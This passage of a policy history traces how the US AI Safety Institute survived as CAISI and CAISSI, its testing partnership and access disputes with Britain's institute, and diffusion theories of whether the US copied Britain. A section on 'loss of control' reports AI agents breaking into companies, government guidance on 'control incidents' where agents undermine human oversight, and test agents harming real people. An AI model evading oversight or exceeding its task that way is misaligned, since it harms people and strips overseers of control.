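The institute's survival can be judged by its organisation, its purpose and its working relations with Britain. The organisation survived if the office kept operating, under any name, with staff, money and the job of dealing with AI companies. Its purpose survived if the office still tried to assess independently how dangerous the most advanced models were, and to help others do the same. Its working relations with Britain survived if the two institutes still tested models together and shared what they learned. These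 can have different outcomes, because an office can keep its budget but take on a different job, and scientists can go on cooperating while their governments quarrel.

### The organisation

Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the tasks it had given NIST and the reports it had required from developers. It did not abolish the institute, because the order had not mentioned it. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. The Commerce Department could have used that review to close the institute, but did not.

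The institute's staff were less secure. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025. Most of her staff were new, and the administration was dismissing recent hires across the government that winter.

Britain was the first to drop "safety" from its institute's name, when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute went on testing models much as before, so a change of name is weak evidence that an institute has lost its purpose.

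In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, "re-established" (NIST's word) the American institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the administration's AI Action Plan, released a month later, CAISI was to work with leading American developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It was also to study Chinese models, including for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

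CAISI also gained access to more companies. Under Biden the institute had testing agreements with only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. By June 2026 CAISI had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that covered research and testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The government had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives.

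The centre's leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The centre's second renaming came in autumn 2026. It was still using the name CAISI in August. On 29 September Trump signed his order on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency updated the next day, uses the new term, and by 12 October the press was calling the centre CAISSI. This change matters less than the one in 2025, which came with a new mission. In 2026 officials were mostly substituting one term for another, and they did so outside NIST too. For example, the National Security Agency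 now has a Super Intelligence Security Center.

Funding has hardly changed. ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The Biden administration had wanted four times that $10 million for 2025, but the Trump administration has not cut the centre's budget below the institute's original ceiling.

The organisation has therefore survived, though with the same small budget and no permanent director.

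### The purpose

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's present mission, which is the one Lutnick gave it in 2025, but with "AI" changed to "SI". The table compares this mission with the plans of November 2023.

| Subject | Plans of November 2023 | Mission since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The "full spectrum", from biological weapons to bias and disinformation | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
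| Tests of American models | Evaluations, including red-teaming | Unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements |
| Tests of foreign models | Not among the listed functions | Tests of adversaries' systems for backdoors, other security flaws and foreign influence |
| Guidance | Safety and security, watermarks, discrimination, transparency and privacy | Security |
| Other governments | Cooperation with partners such as Britain's institute | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

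The clearest loss is the part of Harris's programme on harm to people in daily life, such as discrimination by algorithms, which the new mission does not mention.

The testing of dangerous capabilities changed less. The centre is industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, nearly the same role that Biden's national security memorandum gave the institute in October 2024. Hacking and biology were also main subjects of the institute's tests that year, so work on those dangers could have continued at the centre with little change.

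He might have noticed that the purpose of the results had changed. In March 2026 Andrew Kane, the centre's chief of staff, presented its five focus areas in slides that NIST (2026) published: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing can serve all of these aims, since buyers want products that work and cannot easily be hijacked. But an office that wants American models to sell abroad also has a reason not to publicise their faults, a conflict that the founding plans did not create so directly.

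#### Loss of control returns

The phrase "demonstrable risks" seemed to leave out loss of control, one of the four subjects Britain's institute started with. In mid-2025 many people considered the idea of an AI system escaping its operators speculative, but in the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into real companies.

In October the centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise human oversight or the limits on its task. The agencies advise companies to monitor for unexpected activity, protect the monitors, keep evidence, and shut down what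 the agent is doing. They also advise companies to verify and strengthen an agent's containment before restarting it, notify the government, and share information with the public.

These practices are voluntary, although Trump's new AI task force had announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. Still, the agencies were writing about loss of control, a danger that the 2025 mission did not name. The word "demonstrable" covered that danger once there were incidents to cite.

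#### What the centre publishes

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) based this on press reporting that cited several people familiar with the matter. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

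That description is too broad. On 17 July the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) found that at its release it was probably the most capable open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Its hacking skills were similar to those of an American model released about four months earlier. Six days later, the centre published a joint assessment with Britain of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The incident practices followed in October. In November the centre published a draft on measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

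None of these publications reports on a new American model, and American models appear in the July assessments only for comparison. The instruction may have covered only American models, or it may have covered all models but taken full effect only after July, since NIST's updates include no later model assessments.

The public had been getting few such reports anyway. The model evaluations in NIST's updates from the centre's first year cover products from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the only ones devoted to American models are the two joint reports with Britain from late 2024. A halt in June 2026 would therefore mostly have continued an existing pattern. There is a case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of what a model can do to a computer network may help an attacker choose a tool. But that case applies to methods and worked examples, and much less to a plain statement that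 a model performed badly on safeguards, which the centre was willing to publish about Chinese models.

#### Another president's order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own executive order on testing frontier models. It set a deadline for a framework of cybersecurity tests that would measure, before a model's wider release, how well it can hack. A White House official said in early August that the framework was complete. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, stressed that companies would take part voluntarily, at the government's invitation. The centre has a role in this pre-deployment testing, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

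A little over sixteen months after revoking Biden's order, Trump issued one that asked for the same general kind of tests. The testing had continued after the revocation, but it again depended partly on a president's order, which a later president could also revoke.

Outsiders could not tell how demanding the new tests were. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework. That month Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration did not say how it would monitor them. A secret framework might still meet Sunak's objection to companies marking their own homework if the government does the testing itself, but the public cannot check whether it does.

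#### Closer to the White House

In October The Information, a technology news site, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. According to Reuters' summary, they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

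The Associated Press published a slightly different account on 8 November. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Nobody announced a formal transfer, and the centre still belongs to NIST.

Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this work. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

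In 2024 the institute had scientific independence but no visible influence on any model release. A tester whose results reach the national cyber director may get flaws fixed faster. But much of NIST's appeal as a home for the institute was its reputation for neutrality. If the people who promote American AI also supervise the testers, a favourable result will persuade fewer people, even when correct.

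The purpose has partly survived. The government still tests frontier models for some of the most serious dangers, and more companies take part than before. It no longer considers discrimination or privacy part of the testers' job, and it tells the public little about what it finds in American models.

### Relations with Britain

The partnership with Britain did not depend on Biden's executive order. The memorandum of April 2024 was a separate document. Because it was not binding, the new administration could have ignored it, but the two institutes worked together in 2025 on flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products.

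In September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed a wider memorandum on technology, the Technology Prosperity Deal. Its terms on AI include a partnership in which the two institutes would work towards best practice in measuring AI models and setting standards for them, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. The deal describes the institutes' common aim as secure innovation, a phrase that echoes both of their new names. By signing it, Trump's administration endorsed much of the 2024 partnership in its own words.

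The United States suspended the deal within three months, in December 2025, over trade disputes that had little to do with testing AI, including Britain's tax on digital services and its rules on food. Suspending the deal is different from terminating it, which requires written notice under the text. The suspension did not stop the institutes from working together, whatever the deal's formal status has been since.

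Seven months later, on 23 July 2026, the institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released the model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July, so defenders had a few days' notice. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a company's network, in which it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the American models most skilled at hacking.

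*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is narrower than the joint reports of 2024, since it covers only hacking. But it looks more like joint work in that the two institutes give a single set of results without saying who ran which tests, whereas in 2024 each published its own tests alongside the other's. They also compared Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards had been switched off, which takes a good deal of cooperation from developers.

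A Chinese model was an easier subject for the partnership than new American models, because both governments wanted to know what the Chinese model could do and neither had to protect an American company's secrets.

### The dispute over unreleased models

In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the UK institute its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to test before release. The company announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other domestic and international partners.

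On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The same day, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, met Trump at the United Nations in New York. In a speech there, Burnham committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely, and UK AISI was to play a key role.

Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request covered the models launched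 on 22 September and called the request the institute's second blow that month.

If the reports are right, one of the two men Lutnick had invited to manage the American centre ran the office that was withholding models from the centre's British partner. The technical staff may not have wanted this, since the Kimi K3 assessment two months earlier suggests that they were getting on well with their British counterparts.

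#### The security reason

A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models first to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that reviewing first had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

The reason has some merit. The best American models could complete most of a simulated network attack, and in the tests of Kimi K3 they built the most serious kind of software exploit in about half of the tasks, on average. A government that learns of such skills before anyone else has time to repair its own systems, and giving more organisations early access increases the risk that a model will leak. Earlier in 2026 the US government had gone further and blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national,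 according to Bloomberg. Agents in one of the UK institute's hacking tests had also recently acted against real people by accident, but the official's reported remarks do not mention that incident, so it may have played no part in the decision.

The claim about "every new frontier model" is harder to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving the UK institute unreleased models since 2024, under both Biden and Trump. The official may have meant a rule the administration had adopted only recently.

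#### The British concern

Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, acknowledged that it had not had access to Mythos 5.1. The White House presented the arrangement as an order of testing, but if the American review lasts until launch day, it effectively excludes British testers from influencing the safeguards before release.

Britain also had no good substitute, because the UK institute had no right to access any American model. Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but it had to wait for a review by the US government, whose own testing centre had about an eighth of the UK institute's budget and no permanent head. This comparison overstates the gap, because the US government could also draw on other agencies, including the National Security Agency. But the UK institute's findings had helped American companies fix their products, and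 the wait meant those companies would lose that help when it was most useful.

#### The reversal

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, interpreted this as a softer stance on international work on AI safety. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, and the published accounts do not explain the reversal.

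The reversal restored permission to share models but did not commit companies to sharing them, and the White House could still make the same request for the next model. The UK institute was still publicly naming its American counterpart as a partner on 12 October, so the working relationship had survived both a suspended trade deal and a dispute over access. But the dispute showed that the relationship gives the UK institute access to unreleased American models only while the White House allows it.

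### What survival can and cannot show

Trump revoked Biden's order in his first hours in office, and his officials removed "safety" from the institute's name, but he kept the institute open. This suggests that its support extended beyond the people who had written Biden's AI policy. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the renamed centre more money and backing, and members of both parties have tried to establish it in law. The security agencies write guidance with it, and officials who worry about China want someone to evaluate Chinese models.

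Alternatively, the institute may have survived because few people in power cared about it, and an office that costs $10 million a year is hardly worth the trouble of abolishing. The flat budget and the turnover of directors fit this explanation. Indifference may explain how the institute got through early 2025, but it does not account for the later Action Plan assignments, the new company agreements, the testing order of June 2026, or the decision to bring the centre's leaders under White House direction. Competition among officials to manage the centre suggests that they considered it useful.

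The support was also selective, since Trump's officials kept only the parts of the institute's work they could use for national security and competition with China. The institute's survival therefore shows that a government hostile to Biden's programme still wanted frontier models tested, but it reveals little about support for the broader idea of safety that Harris announced in London.

It is even weaker evidence of how the institute began, because people can have one reason to create an office and another to keep it. By 2025 the institute had trained staff, contracts with developers and working tests, all of which would have been lost if it had closed. By 2026 there were also strong Chinese models and real break-ins by AI agents. None of this existed on 1 November 2023, so it cannot have persuaded Biden's officials to create the institute.

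The institute outlasted the order, but that does not rule out the order as the reason it was created. Biden's officials might have created the institute purely to carry out the order, and Trump's officials might then have found another use for it. Equally, the Americans might have taken the idea from Britain and discovered only later that they needed it.

The later histories of the British and American institutes do not show whether the American one was a copy. Britain's institute came first, so it cannot have been copied from the American one, yet both outlasted the governments that founded them, dropped "safety" from their names and turned towards security. The useful evidence is what American officials knew, wanted and had already arranged before Harris spoke in London.

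## What separates emulation from learning, competition, coordination and parallel response

The claim that the United States copied Britain could mean several things. American officials might have wanted an institute because a respected ally had one, because they concluded from Britain's taskforce that the idea worked, or because they worried that Britain would gain an advantage. Two governments can also end up with nearly identical institutes without either copying the other, because both reacted to the same events or because they planned it together.

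Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), introducing a set of studies on the worldwide spread of free markets and democracy, define policy diffusion as occurring when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's decisions. Their null hypothesis is that governments decide independently, so a researcher who claims diffusion has to show otherwise. They list four mechanisms of diffusion: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Gilardi (2016) reports a consensus on the last three.

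Coercion means that a powerful country uses threats, money or control of information to make a weaker one adopt a policy. Britain had no such power over the United States, so this explanation can be set aside.

### Definitions and examples

A government learns when new evidence changes its beliefs about what a policy does. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, compare this to seeing someone touch a hot burner and deciding not to do the same. For example, more developing countries signed treaties protecting foreign investors in years when such treaties were most strongly associated with inflows of foreign investment. Governments can also learn the wrong lesson. Rich countries that cut public-sector jobs in the 1980s and 1990s paid close attention to evidence that cuts helped the economy and largely ignored evidence that they did not.

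A government emulates when it adopts a policy because of who else has it. Shipan and Volden compare this to a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. Unlike a learner, who looks at the action, they say an imitator looks at the actor. Simmons and colleagues cite the many developing countries that ratified international treaties on welfare rights without having the money to carry them out. Welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries. The poorer governments may still have sincerely accepted a new idea of what a proper state does.

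Much of the theory behind emulation comes from sociology. In their 1983 essay *The iron cage revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same field grow alike even as they try to change. They described coercive, mimetic and normative processes. In the mimetic process, an organisation that is unsure of its goals or methods models itself on one that seems legitimate or successful. AI testing in 2023 fitted this description well, as there were disputes over how to measure safety.

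In the normative process, members of a profession share training and ideas and carry them from one employer to another. The same small group of experts could therefore have persuaded both governments to test frontier models. If so, the two institutes would resemble each other even though neither government imitated the other.

A policy spreads through competition only when a government adopts it to avoid a material loss, such as investment, exports or jobs going to a country that already has the policy. After the United States changed its corporate taxes in 1986, other countries with similar market institutions made similar changes, apparently because they competed with it for investment. An American official who merely did not want to be upstaged by Britain at a summit would be worried about standing, which is closer to emulation, although most people would call it competition.

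In a parallel response, each government acts for domestic reasons or in reaction to a shared event, and would have done so without the other's example. *Qualitative methods for the study of policy diffusion* (Starke, 2013) describes a case from Andrew Karch's research. Legislators in Massachusetts, Oregon and Virginia introduced similar bills in five policy fields at almost the same time, although the states differed greatly in population and politics. The bills followed increased attention to the same subjects in national politics, so no state needed to copy another.

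The usual list of diffusion mechanisms leaves out coordination because diffusion requires one government to respond to a choice another has already made, and two governments that agree in advance on matching policies are not doing that. Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, therefore reserve the word for "uncoordinated interdependence". Clouser McCann (2014), in *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns*, reports that they divide the possible sources of similar policies into similar conditions, diffusion and coordinated action.

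The Basel Accord of 1988, in which central bankers agreed on how much capital international banks should hold, is a familiar example of coordination. But Simmons and colleagues treat it as a mild form of coercion, because the dominant countries set a standard that weaker ones were expected to adopt. Both descriptions can be right, since a few governments may agree on a rule among themselves and leave everyone else little choice but to follow.

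The omission matters here because anyone who looks only for diffusion will look for a leader and a follower, and will treat Britain as the leader because it announced first. If the two governments had coordinated privately, the order of their announcements might have depended only on whose speech was scheduled first.

### What each explanation would lead one to expect

Shipan and Volden studied three kinds of anti-smoking law in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and limits on young people's access to tobacco. They tested for imitation by checking whether the nearest larger city already had the law. For learning, they used the share of the state's population already living under such local laws, reasoning that officials can learn more when more places have tried them.

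A city was about three times as likely to adopt a law in a given year if its nearest larger neighbour had one. More than half of this estimated effect disappeared once the study accounted for the other mechanisms, mainly because some of what looked like imitation was learning. When the analysis was repeated with information that was two years old, the remaining imitation effect fell by nearly half, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. This fits the study's argument that imitators act almost immediately or lose interest, whereas a government that wants to know whether a policy works may have to wait months or years.

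The political scientist Kurt Weyland applied the same reasoning to Latin American pensions. After Chile privatised its pension system, other countries were slow to follow at first. Weyland argued that governments seeking legitimacy would have moved sooner, since news of the reform could reach them instantly, so he doubted that emulation was the main cause.

The table extends these expectations to other kinds of evidence. Most of the entries outside the timing column are inferences from the definitions.

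| Explanation | Timing | Stated reasons | Design | Private discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | After the other government has results | What the other government's work achieved | Keeps what worked and changes what did not | Officials study results and costs |
| Emulation | Soon after the other government acts | Leadership, or doing what responsible countries do | Similar in visible features, such as the name | Officials cite the example before they know what the new body will do |
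| Competition | Once the other government's policy threatens a loss | Jobs, investment and industry | Attractive to the companies at stake | Officials or companies warn of lost business |
| Parallel response | Close together only if a shared event sets the date | A domestic need or the shared event | Fits the country's own laws and agencies | Plans exist before officials hear of the other government's |
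| Coordination | Close together, in either order | Common aims | Parts that fit together | Officials exchange plans before either side announces |

Politicians' stated reasons are probably the weakest evidence. Politicians like to take full credit for a policy and may rename a borrowed idea or hide where it came from, as Starke notes. A speech that doesn't mention the other country is therefore compatible with all five explanations. Records of private discussion are much better evidence, but governments seldom publish them.

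### Galton's problem

In the 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs among many peoples and looked for customs that tended to occur together. The statistician Francis Galton asked how independent those peoples were. If several tribes had taken a custom from a common source, Tylor was counting one invention several times.

Researchers who study diffusion can mistake independent choices for copies, the reverse of the error that worried Galton. Before they claim diffusion, they have to rule out separate domestic causes, a common shock and chance. Starke calls a pattern that fails this check "spurious diffusion". Britain and the United States faced common shocks in 2023, including the release of GPT-4 and the approach of the Bletchley summit.

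Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, showed how easily the second mistake can happen. Governments in their model choose policies over two periods. Each government knows how well a policy fits its ideology, but at first it does not know how large the benefits that people of any ideology would welcome will be. It may find out between the periods and can then choose again.

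Volden and colleagues worked out two versions of a model, one in which a government learns only from its own experience and one in which governments also learn from one another's experiments. The versions had so much in common that the researchers concluded that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

An example, not from their paper, shows how this could happen. Two neighbouring states with similar politics each try a job-training scheme, one a year later because of its budget cycle. Neither pays attention to the other. If the scheme works equally well in both, they will both keep it or both drop it. A researcher who saw that two similar neighbours had the same policy, adopted a year apart, might easily report that the second state had learned from the first.

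A later computer simulation by the political scientist Christian Adam supported the warning that clusters of similar policies can produce false positives. Adam suggests looking instead for policies that keep changing while the politics stay the same. That method will not work for the US institute, which the Biden administration created only once.

Still, the model's two versions differ in ways that could be used to design tests. One difference to look for is delay, since a government has a reason to wait and let another take the risk only if it can learn from the other's experiment. The United States did not wait for the UK institute's results, but it could still have learned from the British taskforce.

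### Testing a single case

Statistical methods like those used on the 675 cities need many cases, but here there are only two governments and one possible act of copying. Gilardi (2010) found that even with many cases, the evidence usually cannot separate the mechanisms convincingly. The alternative is process tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs a decision from drafts, dates, correspondence and interviews, and asks at each step what one would expect to find under each rival explanation.

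Sometimes this produces "smoking gun" evidence. Starke mentions policymakers who copied the text of foreign legislation along with its mistakes, which hardly anyone would reproduce independently. Weyland found evidence nearly as strong in Bolivia. Helga Salinas, the finance ministry's budget director, attended a business conference where the main speaker was José Piñera, the architect of Chile's pension reform. She took him aside and continued the conversation over lunch. In an interview, she described the meeting as a turning point, and Bolivia's privatisation project began with it.

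Process tracing can also weaken an explanation. Weyland found that in most cases the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund supported pension privatisation in Latin America only once it was under way, although many people had assumed that the two organisations pushed governments into it.

The method is better at showing that one country influenced another than at showing how. Salinas's lunch is strong evidence that Bolivia took the idea from Chile, but Chile's results (learning) or Piñera's reputation (closer to emulation) may have persuaded her. A document showing that American officials discussed Britain's plans in October 2023 would leave the same doubt, and would also fit coordination. Distinguishing among these explanations would require knowing what the officials said about those plans and whether they had already decided to create an institute.

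A lack of direct documentary evidence proves little, because officials may have agreed something by telephone or never released the record. A firm date can be more decisive. If a dated American plan for an institute existed before any official in Washington had heard of the British one, the Americans could not have copied the British decision to create one.

### How much the six-day gap proves

Evidence favours an explanation only to the extent that it would be more likely if that explanation were true than if a rival were. Bayes' rule states this exactly:

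posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one explanation against another before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose the American announcement came within a week of the British one, and the two possible explanations are emulation and parallel response. Emulators act fast, so if the Americans were emulating Britain, the probability of such a short gap might be 0.9 (all the probabilities here are illustrative). If they were acting for their own reasons, the probability depends largely on whether both governments were working towards the Bletchley summit. With that shared deadline, a short gap was likely anyway, perhaps 0.6. Without it, the Americans could have chosen almost any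 week of the year, and the probability might be only 0.1.

| Rival to emulation | Likelihood ratio | Chance of emulation, from even odds | Chance of emulation, from odds of 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel response with a shared deadline | 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 | 60% | 33% |
| Parallel response without one | 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 | 90% | 75% |

The last two columns assume that these are the only possible explanations. The six-day gap is the same in both rows, but the deadline reduces it from strong to slight evidence of emulation. Anyone who finds the gap suspicious is probably assuming the conditions in the second row.

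The starting odds that the United States imitated Britain are a matter of judgement. Shipan and Volden found that large cities imitated less than small ones, which might justify odds below even for a superpower imitating a smaller ally, though a finding about cities may not apply to countries. Someone more impressed by Britain's early lead in testing would start with higher odds.

The figure of 0.9 may also be too high, because six days is very little time to hear of an idea, persuade a department and the White House, and write the announcement. If the probability under emulation is instead 0.45, its ratio to the probability under a shared deadline becomes 0.75, and the six-day gap counts slightly against emulation. The right figure depends on what the Americans were supposedly emulating. Before Sunak's speech, they could have known about the British taskforce for months, and perhaps about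 the plan to make it an institute.

The gap between the announcements does not help distinguish emulation from coordination, because two governments that had arranged matching announcements around a summit would probably also have made them within a week of each other. If that probability is also 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

Several clues can be combined by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if each adds new information. If the summit explains both why Harris announced the US institute in London and why she did it that day, counting the place and the date as separate clues would repeat Tylor's mistake of treating related cases as independent.

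### Five questions instead of one

The calculation needs explanations that exclude each other, and "the United States copied Britain" and "the United States acted for its own reasons" do not. Both can be true of different parts of the institute. It is better to ask five questions:

- Function: why did the US government decide that a public body should test frontier models itself?
- Name: why did it call that body the AI Safety Institute?
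- Date: why did it announce the institute on 1 November 2023?
- Organisational form: why did it create an office inside NIST, with a consortium attached?
- Partnership: why did the two governments agree that their institutes would work together?

Other policies have had similarly mixed origins. American states created enterprise zones, poor urban areas with special tax and regulatory rules, mostly in years when a federal law seemed most likely. According to Karen Mossberger's study, which Starke uses as an example, federal incentives did much to stimulate the states' interest. The prospect of federal action may explain when a state acted, but the state could still have copied the design of its zones from a neighbour.

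The function is the most important of the five because most of what the institute did depended on it. It is hard to attribute to Britain alone, since an official could have taken the idea from the companies and non-profits already testing models. The name is much less important but easier to trace. Any government worried about frontier models might decide to test them, but it could give the testing office many different names, so a close match needs some explanation.

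A difference in form between the two institutes does not prove that the Americans acted independently, because governments can respond to another country's choice by doing something different. The Soviet Union, for example, could not afford carrier fleets like the US Navy's, so it invested in submarines, anti-ship missiles and land-based aircraft to counter them. American officials could also have borrowed the idea of an institute from Britain and housed it in NIST because that was the agency they had.

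The partnership is the only part that must have involved coordination, since neither government could have created it alone. That does not show that they also coordinated the founding of the US institute. The United States could have decided to create an institute before approaching Britain, or Britain could have proposed a partnership and so given the United States a reason to create one. Telling these apart would require knowing when the partnership talks began and whether the United States had already decided to create its institute by then.

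## The case that the United States copied Britain

The argument that the United States copied Britain has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Britain acted first.
2. American officials knew what Britain was doing.
3. The American body had the same name as the British one and similar tasks.
4. Biden's executive order did not require such a body.
5. The British example therefore probably caused at least part of the American choice.

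The conclusion could be true even if the Americans also had reasons of their own, and whether they emulated Britain, learned from it or competed with it. But the four premises do not guarantee even this modest conclusion, because they could all be true if the two governments had planned their institutes together.

### Who acted first, and who knew

Sunak's announcement came six days before Harris's, and Britain already had people at work. On 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that it was 18 weeks old and was building the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

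However, governments do not always announce things in the order they decide them. In Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), a British official said that the United States had told Britain "months ago" of its plans for an institute, and that the announcement was timed for the summit. If so, the Americans were planning an institute well before Sunak's speech, and perhaps before the British were. The official was anonymous and had a motive for saying this, since journalists were asking whether the Americans had upstaged Sunak.

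Emran Mian, a senior civil servant in Donelan's department, gave MPs a somewhat different impression a week later. He said the United States had "confirmed shortly before the summit" that it would create an institute, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Both accounts could be right if the Americans raised the idea in the summer and confirmed it in October. Neither includes a date, and "shortly before the summit" could mean before or after Sunak's speech. Britain was the first to announce an institute, but nobody has shown that it decided to create one before the United States did.

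The second premise is easier to establish. By 1 November, the White House had named the planned British institute in a fact sheet. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told the same MPs that the British had been in touch with the White House and the Commerce Department weekly and then daily. Press reports before the summit had described a British plan to turn the taskforce into an "AI Safety Institute", so the name may have reached Washington before Sunak used it in public.

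Such close contact also weakens the argument, because ideas could have travelled in either direction. British officials might have heard about an American plan on one of those calls and hurried to announce theirs first. There is no evidence that they did, but the second premise fits that story just as well.

### Raimondo's sentence at Bletchley

Gina Raimondo told the summit about the American institute on the day of Harris's speech. In one sentence of her prepared text, she welcomed "the UK's launch of its AI Safety Institute" and said the United States would create "its own" at NIST "to fulfill priorities of the Executive Order".

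The welcome shows that she knew about the British institute and was happy to mention the two together. It shows little else, because she was a guest at a British summit and had just thanked Sunak and Donelan for hosting it. She also spoke a day before Britain launched its institute.

"Its own" is the phrase that best supports copying, because people usually talk about getting their own version of something when somebody else already has one. But Raimondo could have used the same words to distinguish two institutes that the governments had planned together. She may also have been politely telling the summit that the United States would not rely solely on the UK institute's work, which Sunak had offered to the world.

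The reference to the order is the best evidence in the sentence for a domestic origin, but it describes the institute's purpose, not where the idea came from. Even if American officials had borrowed the idea from Britain, they would have needed an American reason for carrying it out, and the order Biden had signed two days earlier was the obvious one. "Priorities" is also a loose word, since an agency can fulfil a priority in many ways, and Raimondo did not claim that the order called for an institute.

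Only a semicolon connects the British and American parts of the sentence, so the grammar does not make one the cause of the other. The exact wording is also weak evidence, because Raimondo departed from her prepared text. *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023) quotes her telling academics and companies in the audience that she would "almost certainly be calling on" many of them to join the consortium, a line that is not in the prepared version.

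Raimondo still did not describe Britain as a model in later speeches. When she signed the memorandum in April 2024, she recalled only her promise at Bletchley to set up a partnership. That November, she told the first meeting of the international network of institutes that a little over a year earlier there had been "no major government initiatives" to advance the science of AI safety (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*). This seems to overlook the British taskforce, which had existed since the spring of 2023, but she was congratulating her audience on a year's progress rather than tracing who had thought of what.

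### The same name

The matching name is the best evidence for copying. NIST already had a cybersecurity "center", and Trump's officials later renamed the institute a "center", so "institute" was not the only natural choice. But the words in the name were in wide use that autumn. Britain was hosting an AI Safety Summit, Biden's order set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, and NIST is itself an institute.

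Suppose, for illustration, that officials copying Britain would have used the British name 90% of the time, and officials working independently would have arrived at it 30% of the time. The match then triples the odds of copying against independence, which turns even odds into a 75% probability of copying. But, like the six-day gap, the match barely helps distinguish copying from coordination.

A copied name would not show that the United States copied the institute itself. Officials might have already decided to open a testing office at NIST, then taken the British name because it would make the partnership easier to explain.

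### A different design

The institutes did have similar tasks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups them with Japan's as a "first wave" of technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. All three concentrate on safety evaluations, and their core functions are research, standards and cooperation.

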